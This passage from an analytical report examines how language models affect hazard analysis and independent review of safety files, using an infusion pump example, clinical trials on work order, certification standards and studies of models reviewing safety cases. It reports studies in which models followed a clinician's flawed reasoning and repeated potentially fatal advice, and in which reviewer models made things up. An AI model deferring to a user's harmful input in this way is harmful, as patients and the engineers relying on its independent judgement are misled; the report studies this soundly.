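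Using the model only for formatting gives 0.85 × (1 − 0.03 × 0.5), or about 84 per cent. The small loss comes from tasks that look clerical but aren't. For example, a model asked to remove duplicates might merge "too much drug, motor fault" with "too much drug, gravity flow", and the second cause would disappear from the table. Siddique assumes a 3 per cent chance of such an error for half of the hazards. If that chance is 15 per cent, the result falls to 79 per cent.

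When the engineer works first, she still finds her 85 per cent, and the model can find 65 per cent of what she missed. Siddique takes 30 per cent off the model's contribution because the engineer's table may steer it towards her view of the pump, and another 30 per cent off the remainder because the engineer rejects some good suggestions. The result is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65, or about 90 per cent.

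### Faults in the calculation

Siddique says that the inputs are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. Siddique also claims that the paper's conclusions hold across a wide range of input values. Some of the conclusions do, but the ranking of the arrangements depends heavily on how Siddique set up each formula.

The 88 per cent figure for working separately comes from three engineers and a model, but the 85 per cent it supposedly improves on comes from one engineer. The same formula can also be applied to one engineer, or to engineers without a model.

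| Number of engineers | With the model | Without the model |
|---|---|---|
| One | 84.3% | 77.5% |
| Three | 87.9% | 87.8% |

With three engineers, the model adds almost nothing, so nearly all of the apparent benefit comes from the two extra engineers. With one engineer, the model adds almost seven points, but the starting figure is wrong. By this formula, an engineer alone finds 77.5 per cent of the hazards, although Siddique began by assuming 85 per cent. The 88 and 85 per cent figures therefore aren't comparable.

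The two-point lead of engineer first over working apart has a similar cause. Only the working-apart formula includes hazards that everybody misses. The engineer-first formula has no such hazards, although the same engineer and the same model would presumably have the same blind spots. If we take the engineer-first formula and simply hide her table from the model, the steering disappears and the result rises from 90 to 92 per cent. On equal assumptions, then, working apart does slightly better. (Seeing her table might also help a model to concentrate on the gaps, but the formula has no term for that.)

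Siddique also applies a shorter schedule only when the model drafts. The paper suggests that engineers working apart would keep 85 per cent of their ability under time pressure, but the formula leaves this out. If an engineer who goes first lost the same 15 per cent, the result would fall from 90 to 81 per cent, which is worse than with enough time and no model. The formulas also omit the wrong rows that a model adds.

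The break-even point is the more useful result. If the model finds 65 per cent of the hazards, having it draft first matches the engineer working alone when she keeps about 67 per cent of her ability to find what is missing. Siddique assumes she keeps 10 per cent. In Skitka's flight simulator, students with the computer aid caught 59 per cent of the events it failed to announce, and students without it caught 97 per cent, so those with the aid kept about 61 per cent of their ability. With that figure, Siddique's formula gives 83 per cent of the hazards found, which is two points below the engineer alone rather than 17. The real loss may be greater, because watching a gauge is much easier than thinking of an unlisted hazard, but the experiment does not support a figure as low as 10 per cent.

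Siddique's criticism of the rules for tools also still holds. Under those rules, a tool's output is either right or wrong, and the next question is whether somebody would catch the errors. But a plausible list with a hazard missing doesn't look like a malfunction. Siddique wants certifiers to examine the whole way of working, including who did what first. That is sensible even if the loss is only two points, because the same model can make an analysis better or worse depending on when the engineer sees its output.

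### Experiments on order

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the order of human and machine work with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-ray images of dogs for 33 possible findings, with help from an image-recognition program. Eleven saw the program's results together with the image. The other eight recorded their own findings first, then saw the results and could change their answers.

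Radiologists who saw the program's results at once followed its flags more often, reporting 71 per cent of flagged findings, compared with 65 per cent for those who had answered first. For the findings on which experts agree most, they were more accurate than the other group when the program was right (96 against 94 per cent) and less accurate when it was wrong (62 against 66 per cent). Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91 and 90 per cent. For life-threatening findings, the order made little difference to how often radiologists followed a flag, perhaps because they looked harder at those findings.

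The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5 per cent of those where they and the program disagreed. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the program. The program was more accurate than they were, so they rejected good advice as well as bad. An engineer who has spent a week on her hazard table may be just as unwilling to change it.

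"Cognitive forcing" designs make people think before they accept a computer's answer. According to Fogliato and colleagues, earlier experiments on members of the public had mixed results. Buçinca and colleagues found that people who answered first relied less on wrong advice, Green and Chen found a marginal gain in performance, and an earlier study by Fogliato's group found no difference.

The most relevant trial with a language model is Everett, Bunning and colleagues' *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, in which the two groups of doctors with AI differed in the order of work. The 27 clinicians who saw a diagnosis from a customised GPT-4 before giving their own scored 85 per cent, and the 43 who answered first and then consulted GPT-4 scored 82 per cent. The difference wasn't significant, but the researchers had designed the trial to detect a gap of ten points, so it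 could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the clinicians who saw GPT-4's answer first did significantly better, by 8.9 per cent.

This is evidence against always putting the person first, but GPT-4 alone scored between 87 and 90 per cent, depending on the measure, while the clinicians without it scored 75. In Siddique's formulas, having the model draft first also gives better results if the model is good enough. With an engineer who finds 85 per cent of the hazards, the model has to find about 91 per cent. Above that level, an engineer who goes first rejects too many of the model's good suggestions. The hazard analysis studies described earlier don't show a model reaching that level on an unfamiliar product. If later studies do, engineers will need a different reason for going first, such as the understanding they gain from doing the work.

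#### The model can follow the person too

Everett's trial also exposed a weakness in asking a model to find gaps in someone's work. GPT-4's supposedly independent list of diagnoses contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases when GPT-4 had seen them, and in 3 per cent when it had not. The preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), reports that the prompt had told GPT-4 to do its own analysis before considering the clinician's input. An instruction to ignore the engineer's table may therefore not work, and it is safer not to supply the table.

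Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this steering in 21 variants of eight models, using 61 difficult published cases. In one condition, the models received a clinician's reasoning that omitted the correct diagnosis. On average, they then included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often than when they worked alone. A model that receives a hazard table with a gap in it is in a similar position.

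Individual models varied widely around this average. GPT-4o dropped by 29.8 points. GPT-5 with its reasoning switched off dropped by 10.4 points from 75.5, a loss of about 14 per cent of the correct diagnoses it would otherwise have made. With more reasoning it lost only about 2 to 5 per cent, and one version of Gemini 3 Pro lost nothing. Siddique's assumption of 30 per cent therefore looks too pessimistic for the better models, at least in medicine.

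The models also repeated bad advice. Experts had rated some of the clinician's suggested next steps as potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 78 per cent of these, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11 per cent. The equivalent in a hazard table would be a model that endorses the engineer's inadequate safeguard while looking for missing rows.

Lopez and colleagues found that running a model 20 times and keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32 to 5 per cent. Engineers shouldn't use this filter when they search for hazards, because a rare hazard might appear in only one run out of 20 and a majority vote would discard it. It would be better to keep the rows from every run and accept the extra checking. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure also worked with several models and is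 easy to try.

#### How many good suggestions do people accept?

Siddique assumes that an engineer who goes first accepts 70 per cent of the model's correct additions. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians diagnosed first and then corrected 35 to 47 per cent of their mistakes after seeing the AI's suggestions. The kidney specialists described earlier corrected 48 per cent of the mistakes that GPT-5 could have put right. The veterinary radiologists' figure of 5 per cent isn't quite comparable, because it includes cases where the program was wrong.

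So Siddique was probably too optimistic about the engineer and too pessimistic about the model, and the two errors largely cancel out. If the engineer accepts 35 to 48 per cent of the good suggestions and her table causes the model to lose only 5 per cent of its findings, the engineer-first arrangement finds 88 or 89 per cent of the hazards. If she is as reluctant to accept suggestions as the radiologists were, it finds about 85.5 per cent, and running the model is hardly worthwhile.

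Engineers may be more willing than doctors to accept a suggestion, since adding a row to a hazard table doesn't require them to admit that another row is wrong. Working separately could help here too, because a lead engineer who merges two tables but wrote neither has no earlier answer to defend.

People who work first may also learn from the model's objections. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied a language model that warned clinicians about possible errors, using data from 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Clinicians with the tool made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment than those without it. Over the study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was a serious, "red" warning fell from 45 to 35 per cent, which suggests that clinicians had begun to avoid the mistakes before the tool pointed them out. Of the patients treated with the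 tool's help, 3.8 per cent later said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The study compared the tool with no tool, so it can't show whether another order would have worked as well.

### What each arrangement costs

The comparison of time below uses Siddique's example of a 40-hour analysis. It assumes that the model produces 60 suggestions, that engineers take five minutes to check each one, and that ten of the 40 hours are clerical work, of which the model saves 30 per cent. The hours below rest on these invented figures, and the percentages below come from Siddique's formulas and share their faults.

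| Arrangement | Engineers' hours | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| One engineer, no model | 40 | 85% |
| Model drafts, one engineer checks | 24 | 68% |
| Formatting only | 37 | 84% |
| One engineer and the model, working apart | 45 | 84% |
| Engineer first | 45 | 90% |
| Three engineers and the model, working apart | 125 | 88% |

Only the model-drafts arrangement saves much time, and it does so by dropping the engineer's own full search. In Siddique's formula, giving her back the 16 hours would raise the result only from 68 to 70 per cent, since she would still spend most of them checking the model's rows. To raise it much further, she would have to spend the time searching the pump herself, and the company would then save nothing. A manager who buys a model to shorten hazard analysis is therefore likely to choose the arrangement with the greatest risk of missing something.

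The differences in time were smaller. The veterinary radiologists took a median of 139 seconds per image if they saw the program's results at once and 152 if they answered first, which wasn't a significant difference. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians took 688 seconds per case if they answered first and 631 if they saw GPT-4's answer first. That difference wasn't significant either, but it grew to 92 seconds, or about 15 per cent, and became significant after the researchers excluded six clinicians who hadn't followed the instructions. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies and found no overall difference in time between clinicians with and without a model, though the estimate ranged from about four minutes saved to five minutes lost.

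These results provide little evidence about a hazard analysis that takes a week. A doctor has to read a one-page case whether or not the model has already answered, so answering first adds only a minute or two. An engineer who works first has to do the whole search for hazards, which is the work the model's draft was supposed to save.

Five extra hours are worth spending on a pump that could kill a patient. The engineer can write her table while the model analyses the same documents without access to her work. Running the model costs very little, so the company can then run it again with her table, tell it that she is unsure of the result, and ask it to look for gaps. A company short of time can instead let the model do the formatting and have somebody check that it hasn't merged or dropped any rows.

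## What does independent review of generated evidence require?

To make a review independent, existing standards require a reviewer who is not the author and who, for the most dangerous functions, works for a different department or company. A file written by a language model still needs this separation, but separation no longer guarantees an independent judgment, because a manufacturer and its assessor may use the same model. The reviewer also has to find out which parts the model wrote and look for hazards herself before she reads the model's list.

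### What independence has meant

NASA runs a separate programme for independent verification and validation (IV&V), whose analysts check the software of its most prominent missions. NASA defines three kinds of independence for this work in its 2022 software assurance standard. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Kind | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The analysts had no part in developing the system | An engineer checks a monitor that she helped to design |
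| Managerial | The analysts belong to another organisation, choose what to examine and how, and report without the developers' approval | A project manager steers reviewers away from a late component or edits their report |
| Financial | A group outside the development organisation controls the budget for the checks | A project over budget pays for the overrun by cutting the review |

The analysts attend the developers' technical meetings, because a defect costs more to fix once the developers have settled the design. But the analysts form their own understanding of the system and must run their own tests of every software requirement that traces to a hazard, its cause or a safeguard.

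For Artemis II, NASA's crewed flight around the Moon, the IV&V programme went further and began to build its own safety-case-style argument in GSN. Whitman, Amoroso and colleagues describe this work in *IV&V Assurance Case Design for Artemis II*. About ten analysts were using the argument at the time, and the programme planned to extend it to the whole Artemis team of about 85. The analysts found that building the argument helped them understand the system, which fits Bloomfield's view of where a safety case's value lies. It also took extra effort and training, and no single software tool met their needs.

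Few companies could afford 85 analysts, so other standards require different grades of separation depending on the risk. For cars, the rules are in Part 2 of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018). 42HOW's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, an article from a Chinese car industry site, explains the four grades.

| Grade | Who does the check | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | The check is only advisable, but a different person should do it | The author checks her own work |
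| I1 | A different person must do it | The company skips the check |
| I2 | Someone from another team, with a different direct superior | The reviewer answers to the manager who wants the work finished |
| I3 | Someone from another department or organisation, with separate management, resources and authority over release | The reviewer's own department decides when the product ships |

These grades apply to three kinds of check. A confirmation review examines key documents such as the hazard analysis and the safety case, an audit examines how the company worked, and an assessment evaluates whether the product achieves functional safety. According to 42HOW, the first two mainly establish whether the company followed the standard, and only the assessment covers whether the safety measures are suitable. A generated document could do well in the first two because models are good at producing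 the expected format.

IEC 61508 has a similar scale for the people who assess functional safety. An independent person may be enough at the lowest integrity level, but at the highest, the assessor must come from an independent organisation. The railway software standards also divide roles within a project. At the higher integrity levels, the project manager must not influence the validator's judgement of whether the finished software suits its purpose.

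DO-178C applies independence to individual objectives instead. Rapita Systems, a supplier of testing tools, counts 71 objectives for Level A software, whose failure could destroy an aircraft, and lists 33 that a company must meet "with independence". For Level D, where a failure would have only minor effects, it lists five out of 26. Other published counts of the objectives requiring independence are three lower at every level. For these objectives, the person who verifies an item can't be its author, and the company has to document the separation. A colleague on the same team would qualify, so the aviation rule is closer to I1 than to I3.

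### What changes when a model writes the file

Under all these rules, the company first has to know who the author is. Suppose an engineer has a model write the pump's hazard table and then checks the table herself. The company should treat her as the author and find another reviewer, even though the model produced the text, because she chose the documents and wrote the prompt. If she wrongly believes that the clamp closes by itself and puts that in the prompt, the table will probably have no row for an open clamp, and she'll see nothing wrong with it.

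*Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* (2024) discusses a precedent in the rules for tools. The paper comes from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group for the aviation software standards, and is informational, with no official force. At the two most demanding tool qualification levels, the person who writes the cases for checking a tool where it is used should not be the person who developed it. If the tool is a rented model, whoever wrote the prompts shouldn't write the checks either, because the prompts determine much of what the model does. Read literally, the rule would allow this, because the AI laboratory developed the model.

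Reviewers also learn a lot by questioning authors. If a reviewer asks why the monitor is independent of the motor controller, an engineer may reply that she traced both circuits or admit that she assumed it, and either answer is useful. A model will give a reason too, but it generates that reason when asked, and the reason may have nothing to do with how it produced the original claim. An engineer who accepted the model's claim can answer properly only if she looked at the circuits herself.

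The volume of evidence was less of a problem when people wrote it, because people write more slowly than they read. A team might need a week to produce 40 hazard rows, which a reviewer could check in a little over three hours at five minutes a row. A model can write 400 rows in a morning, which would take the reviewer about 33 hours to check.

Reviewers who are short of time look for weak spots, such as a blank table cell, a paragraph left over from the last product, or a term that two chapters use differently. These often show where the author was rushed or didn't understand the subject. A language model writes as smoothly about things it has no information on as about everything else. So reviewers of its text have to choose which claims to check by how much harm a false one would do, rather than by how the text reads.

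The grades of independence cover people and organisations but not their tools. An assessor from another company can meet grade I3 even if she summarises the file with the same model that drafted it. If that model tends to miss gravity flow, it may leave the hazard out of the table and then miss the gap when summarising, which would be a common-cause failure. Assessors should therefore declare which models they used and for what, and should search for hazards without using the model that wrote the draft.

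### Reviewing the pump's file

Suppose the pump company sends its file to an outside assessor. A model drafted the 40-row hazard table and a safety argument with 120 citations, and the company's engineers edited both. (The numbers are invented.)

The assessor starts with the record of who or what produced each claim, from which documents, and who accepted it. If the company kept no such record, she has to treat everything as unchecked. Siddique suggests three questions for this stage:

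- How did the engineers and the model divide each part of the analysis, and who worked first?
- If the model drafted first, what evidence shows that it is good enough at comparable work for this to do no harm?
- Where did the safety claims come from, and did anyone do more than edit the model's text?

The second question will rarely get a good answer. On Siddique's assumed figures, the model would have to find about 84 per cent of the hazards by itself, and few companies will have measured what share it finds on comparable products. If the company hasn't, Siddique would want it to justify its choice explicitly. The assessor should also ask how many hours the engineers had, since Siddique regards cutting analysis time as a safety decision.

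Next she searches for hazards herself, without opening the table. She works from the drawings and the manual and spends a morning on a ward. Stein recommends this order for conclusions that matter to safety, so that a qualified person forms a first assessment before seeing the AI's output. The company has to keep the draft out of the first documents it sends her, which may be awkward if the design description already summarises the hazards.

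Suppose an outside reviewer lists 30 hazards and finds 26 of them in the model's table. The company's engineers should add the missing four and then search again, because a table that lacks four hazards that one outsider thought of probably lacks others that she didn't think of.

She then checks whether each cited source supports its sentence under the same conditions. For example, the claim that the monitor stops the motor within two seconds may cite a real report whose times were all measured with fresh batteries. Stein points out that links to sources can also help reviewers find an error that an AI system repeats throughout a file, which they would miss if they judged each finding separately. If one sentence gives a delay in milliseconds and the source gives it in seconds, she should check every other delay against its source.

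For the claims that matter most, the reviewer reruns the tests or watches someone else run them on a pump she picks. She should also choose the test conditions, including a weak battery. If the file contains a formal proof, she runs the proof checker on her own computer and reads the proof's assumptions. A proof that assumes an accurate flow sensor can't show that the pump is safe when the sensor fails.

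These checks test material already in the file. A model used to write the argument that a pump is safe will tend to select facts that support the claim, so the assessor also needs to look for facts against it. For each claim that a patient's life depends on, she writes down what she would expect to find if it were false. Then she looks for it in complaints about the company's earlier pumps, repair records and abandoned test runs. If the file lists 500 trials and the laboratory's log lists 540, she asks what happened in the other 40.

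The reviewer reports to the company's management without first clearing her findings with the engineers who developed the pump. She also needs the power to reject the whole file, including for being too long to review in the time available. If she could only comment, the company could answer each objection with another generated page.

Finally, the reviewer signs a judgement in her own words. Stein wants the person who approves an AI-generated finding to be clearly responsible for whether it is correct, rather than have that responsibility spread across the team, the procedure and the tool's good record. He wants reviewers to record their doubts, the other interpretations they considered, and where they disagreed with the AI. They should also state what they did not examine. "I traced 120 citations, reran 12 tests and did not examine the radio software" is far more useful to the certifier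 than a signature under "reviewed and approved".

### Estimating what the reviewers missed

Some errors will survive even a careful review, and a seeded-error check gives a rough idea of how many. Someone outside the review team plants known errors in a copy of the file, keeps the list secret, and later counts how many the reviewers found. The computer scientist Harlan Mills proposed the method for software in the early 1970s.

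Suppose the planter adds 20 errors. The reviewers find 14 of them, or 70 per cent, along with 21 real errors. If they also found 70 per cent of the real errors, the file contained about

21 × 20 ÷ 14 = 30

real errors, and nine remain. This resembles the fish-counting method that Bloomfield borrowed, with the planted errors in place of the tagged fish.

Twenty planted errors is a small sample, so the estimate is imprecise. Reviewers who find 14 of the 20 could have a true success rate from about 46 to 88 per cent (95 per cent Clopper-Pearson interval). The file would then have had between 24 and 46 real errors, with between three and 25 still undetected. Finding no real errors wouldn't prove that the file had none. If reviewers had a 70 per cent chance of catching each error, they would miss both of two real errors 9 per cent of the time.

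The larger problem is the assumption that reviewers find both kinds of error equally easily. The table shows how the estimate changes if they don't.

| How easily reviewers find real errors | Share of real errors found | Real errors at the start | Real errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little more easily than planted ones | 84% | 25 | 4 |
| Equally easily | 70% | 30 | 9 |
| Half as easily | 35% | 60 | 39 |
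| A quarter as easily | 17.5% | 120 | 99 |

Planted errors are often easier to find than a model's real errors. Whoever plants them needs errors that nobody can dispute afterwards, such as a changed unit, a "more" swapped with a "less", or a citation to the wrong report. A reader can spot many of these on the page. A model's real errors include plausible sentences that only a drawing in another file contradicts, and hazards missing from the table. Reviewers may also read more carefully than usual when they know they are being tested, and both effects make the file look better than it is.

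The person planting errors can make them more like the model's real mistakes by reusing ones that engineers caught in its earlier work. She can also plant omissions by deleting correct rows from the hazard table. If she deletes ten rows and the reviewers notice three of the gaps, the company knows that its review is poor at finding missing hazards, however many wrong units it catches. She should count omissions and wrong entries separately, because a combined figure would hide this weakness. The test still can't measure how well reviewers find hazards that nobody has thought of yet, because each deleted row describes a hazard that somebody already identified.

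The company also has to confine the planted errors to the copy, because a planted dose limit in the real file could harm a patient.

Stein recommends blind tests with inserted errors to see whether reviewers become less alert over the years, rather than to estimate how many errors remain. This use needs a weaker assumption, because the inserted errors only have to be equally hard to find in each test, not as hard to find as the real ones. If reviewers find 14 of 20 inserted errors in one test and 12 in a later one, the fall could easily be chance. A fall from 14 to five would be hard to explain by chance, and the company should find out whether the reviewers had stopped reading.

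### Why pay for it?

The best reason to require independent review is that a generated argument provides little evidence without it. In the earlier example of 1,000 safety claims, a model wrote plausible arguments for 882 of the true claims and 90 of the false ones. Suppose an independent reviewer rejects 60 per cent of these false claims and 5 per cent of the true ones. That leaves 838 true claims and 36 false ones, which raises confidence in a surviving claim from 90.7 to 95.9 per cent. The same review removes 54 false claims from the model's arguments but only 30 from the careful team's, because the team has already stopped half of its false claims. If the reviewer approves everything, confidence stays at 90.7 per cent, even if she is fully independent.

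NASA reports in its software engineering handbook that its IV&V programme found problems in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station well after they had entered service, although the agency's best engineers had worked on both. By using new methods and new people, the programme found faults that earlier checks had missed and that could have endangered the crew. NASA is describing the value of its own programme here, and it doesn't estimate how many of these faults the developers would have found anyway.

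#### Cost and the shortage of assessors

The pump review might take about 76 hours, with ten minutes for each citation and guesses for the rest.

| Part of the review | Hours | Would a human-written file need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out who or what wrote each part | 4 | Much less of it |
| The assessor's own hazard search | 16 | Useful, but easier to omit |
| Comparing the lists and checking the rows | 6 | Yes |
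| Tracing 120 citations | 20 | Yes |
| Rerunning tests and proofs | 12 | Yes |
| Looking for counter-evidence | 12 | Yes |
| Discussion and written judgement | 6 | Yes |

A proper review of a human-written file would also take most of these hours. But the extra review in the first two items takes 20 hours, and letting the model draft first saved the engineers only 16 in Siddique's example. For a pump that can kill, the extra review could take more time than the model saves. That is an argument against using a model to save money on such a file, but it doesn't make the generated file any safer to accept without review.

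Spending more can't quickly fix a shortage of qualified assessors. An assessor who spends 1,600 hours a year on reviews could handle 21 files of this size. If models let companies write files twice as fast and the number of assessors stays the same, either half the files wait or each gets half the review time, 38 hours. Companies can reduce the assessors' workload by submitting less material. An assessor should be able to insist that a hazard table contain only rows that one of the company's engineers has examined and is ready to defend.

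#### Isn't ordinary review enough?

Engineers already review each other's work, and industry accepts the output of uncertified tools on that basis, as Ji notes. For generated code and tests, ordinary review is mostly enough, because a colleague can check them without knowing how the model produced them.

Ordinary review works less well for a hazard table, because the reviewer usually starts by reading the table. The experiments on automation bias suggest that she will then notice fewer of the missing hazards, though those experiments didn't involve safety engineers. A company could test the benefit of a separate search at fairly little cost by deleting ten rows from a good hazard table and giving the table to two groups of engineers, one of which makes its own list of hazards first. If both groups noticed the same number of gaps in the same total time, the company could drop the separate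 search.

#### Assessors have the same blind spots

An assessor who works for a different employer may still have studied the same textbooks as the authors and come from the same industry. Doing her own hazard search protects her from being biased by the model's draft, but she can still miss hazards that everyone in her profession overlooks.

Siddique offers a way to choose useful reviewers. He divides competence in safety engineering into knowledge of how the product works, knowledge of standards, experience of how systems fail in use, understanding of the setting, and judgement about risk. He considers models good at work that mainly needs knowledge of standards and documents, and weaker on experience, setting and judgement. An assessor who mainly knows the standards would therefore have the same strengths as the model. For the pump, a technician who has repaired a few hundred, or a nurse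 who loads one every day, would probably find more of what the model missed.

Stein adds that reviewers need to know the AI system, including the kinds of issues it handles badly. He compares this to engineers knowing the limits of the computer codes they use for safety analysis. He would make this knowledge part of a reviewer's qualifications.

#### Review can turn into a formality

The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which didn't check the work properly, and adding another signature wouldn't have helped. Stein likewise distinguishes a human signature at the end of an AI-generated process from a real review of the analysis.

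He wants organisations to monitor the reviewers as well as the model, by recording how often reviewers accept or change its output, how often they disagree, how deeply they check, and how well they do in blind tests. Blind tests help organisations interpret a high acceptance rate. If reviewers accept 98 per cent of a model's rows, the model is probably good if they also find 16 of 20 planted errors, but they have probably stopped checking if they find only four.

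Stein also wants periodic audits of the whole process. He recommends regular practice without AI, which is possible only if the organisation keeps its older analysis tools and makes the underlying data available without the AI. Formal rules won't achieve much if managers blame a late project on the reviewer who challenged the model.

Assessors also face financial pressure. A manufacturer usually chooses and pays the private body that assesses its product, so that body may meet the independence requirements of grade I3 but not NASA's definition of financial independence. An assessor who rejects a 500-page generated file may lose the next contract. A fee set in advance that increases with the file's length would at least remove the incentive to skim it.

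### Matching the review to the risk

A company can't spend 76 hours on every document a model touches. NASA's standard acknowledges that independent checks can't cover all of a project's software and tells analysts to put the most effort where faults are both likely and serious. Stein limits the separate first assessment to cases where an undetected error would justify the cost, in line with EASA's principle of proportionate effort. For the pump company, that might lead to something like this:

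| Generated artefact | Reviewer | Extent of the review |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected grammar in the user manual | The author | Compare the old and new text, especially numbers and warnings |
| Unit tests for the display | A colleague | Read the tests beside the requirements, run them and plant faults |
| Hazard rows for a fault that could delay treatment | Someone from another team | Separate search for hazards, all rows, a sample of citations |
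| Hazard table and safety argument for over-infusion | Someone from another organisation | The full procedure, with a seeded-error check |

Checking a random sample of citations saves time but can miss errors. If a reviewer traces 60 randomly chosen citations and finds nothing wrong, the 3/*n* rule gives 95 per cent confidence that no more than about one in 20 citations in the whole file is wrong. In a file with 1,200 citations, that could still mean about 60 bad ones. This may be tolerable for background material, but the reviewer should trace every citation behind a claim that a patient's life depends on.

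As with integrity levels, a hazard missing from the analysis would make the related parts look less dangerous than they are. The hazard analysis therefore needs the strictest review in the file, and the company should finish that review before using the results to decide what else can get a lighter review.

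## Can a second language model do the reviewing?

A second language model can find some weaknesses in a safety argument, but nobody has shown that it finds enough to replace a human reviewer. Engineers can check each objection, so the objections can be useful even if many are wrong. They learn little if the model raises none, especially if it makes the same kinds of mistake as the model that wrote the argument.

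Companies and assessors will want to try using a second model as a reviewer, because a proper review of the infusion pump's file could take 76 hours. Researchers have proposed using such a model to check an argument against rules of form, suggest defeaters, or translate parts of the argument into logic for another program to check.

### Checking the form of an argument

The GSN standard sets out four review steps, each harder than the one before. Reviewers trace how each claim connects to its evidence, look for structural errors such as circular reasoning, check that the wording is complete and unambiguous, and judge whether the argument is convincing.

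Yu and colleagues wrote prompts for these steps and gave them to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models reviewed four human-written cases, three about safety and one about security. Using three styles of prompt and running each combination five times produced 960 reviews.

One of the cases concerns a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers. The case includes the goal "'Overinfusion' is mitigated" but provides nothing to support it. DeepSeek-R1 flagged the gap and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. But the case also uses the same label, G3, for a goal about underinfusion, which does have support. Gemini flagged both goals as lacking evidence.

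In one of its reviews, GPT-4.1 found all five repeated labels in the pump case. All four models missed some repeated labels in other reviews, and they also missed some unsupported goals. A language model is an odd choice for this work, because an ordinary program can list every repeated label and unsupported goal and will give the same answer each time.

One of the researchers scored all 960 reviews from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for how informative, coherent and useful they were. The table gives the average usefulness score when the prompt included detailed instructions and a worked example.

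| Review step | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting claims to evidence | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Structural errors | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Complete and clear wording | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Convincing argument | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

Three of the four models were most useful for reviewing structure, which requires the least knowledge of the system. On wording, the models' criticisms were often about documents that the cases cited but the models hadn't been given. A company could fix that by supplying the documents.

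The scores can't show how many real weaknesses the models missed, because the researchers had no agreed list of weaknesses to compare the reviews with. Also, only one person did the scoring, although two researchers had first agreed on how to score.

The models also graded the cases, mostly with averages close to 3 out of 5, but they agreed with each other about as often as chance would predict. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. Kappa is a rough measure with only four cases, and it treats a 3 and a 4 as a full disagreement. Still, if grades depend this much on the model, a company could get a better grade by switching reviewers.

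Yu and colleagues still want human reviewers because all four models sometimes made things up and overlooked unsupported goals, and some gave advice too generic to use. The models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

### Suggesting defeaters

Defeaters can attack different parts of an argument. *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters* (Khakzad Shahandashti, 2024) distinguishes three kinds. Suppose the claim is that the pump's monitor stops the motor within two seconds on any battery, and the evidence is the report on 500 trials.

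- A rebutting defeater attacks the claim: a hospital has recorded a stop that took four seconds.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence: the timer used in the trials was running slow.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the step from the evidence to the claim: the trials used only fresh batteries, so the times could all be correct without showing what happens on a weak one.

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *CoDefeater* using GPT-3.5, so the results are dated. They gave the model claims from two safety cases, one claim at a time, and asked for every defeater it could find. One case covered the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beam, and the other covered a drone's battery. People had already written 123 defeaters for these claims. In each safety case, GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of the defeaters and partly matched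 more than a third. Across both, it completely missed 17 (14 per cent).

These percentages are shares of the defeaters that people had written, so they don't show how many of GPT-3.5's suggestions were worth reading. Some were far-fetched, such as objections about budgets. The model also had no information about either system beyond the claim, so it could match only defeaters that can be guessed from the claim. For example, the analysts had objected to the claim that the drone has enough charge for its mission on the grounds that the battery monitor might be inaccurate. A checklist for sensors would suggest the same thing, which is why Graydon and Lehman want researchers to compare models with checklists.

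GPT-3.5 had more trouble with a claim's unstated assumptions. One of the CERN claims relied on detecting the loss of a 10-megahertz signal. The analysts asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, since another of similar frequency might be mistaken for it. GPT-3.5 never raised this. Missing such assumptions is serious. The Nimrod safety case failed partly because of an unstated belief that the aircraft was safe anyway.

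The model also suggested five reasonable defeaters for the drone that the researchers had overlooked. One was that the drone might use extra power dodging interference such as bird attacks, a real hazard that an engineer thinking about batteries could easily forget.

#### What the percentages are shares of

*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) presents a larger study of this use. In eliminative argumentation, engineers write down their doubts about a claim, called defeaters, and gain confidence in the claim by dealing with them one by one. Reviewers assessed 171 generated defeaters, and eight practitioners used the method while working on safety cases.

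| Result | Share of what |
|---|---|
| About 5% were beyond repair, for example irrelevant or incoherent | The 171 generated defeaters |
| About 52% were specific about what was wrong, where and why | The 171 generated defeaters |
| Practitioners added about 32% to their safety cases | The defeaters generated for the practitioners |
| About 23% came only from people and 30% only from the model | Not stated |

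The 5 per cent figure makes the model sound better than it was, because a defeater can be coherent and still not be worth adding. Practitioners left out about two-thirds of the defeaters they received. But they found them easy to review, and especially useful as a check after doing a first pass themselves.

The last row has two natural readings. If both figures are shares of all the defeaters anyone found, then out of every 100, only people found 23, only the model found 30, and both found 47. If each figure is a share of that side's own list, only people found about 17 of every 100, only the model found 25, and both found 58. On either reading, the model added at least a third to the people's list, but a company that relied on the model alone would have missed about a fifth of all the defeaters found.

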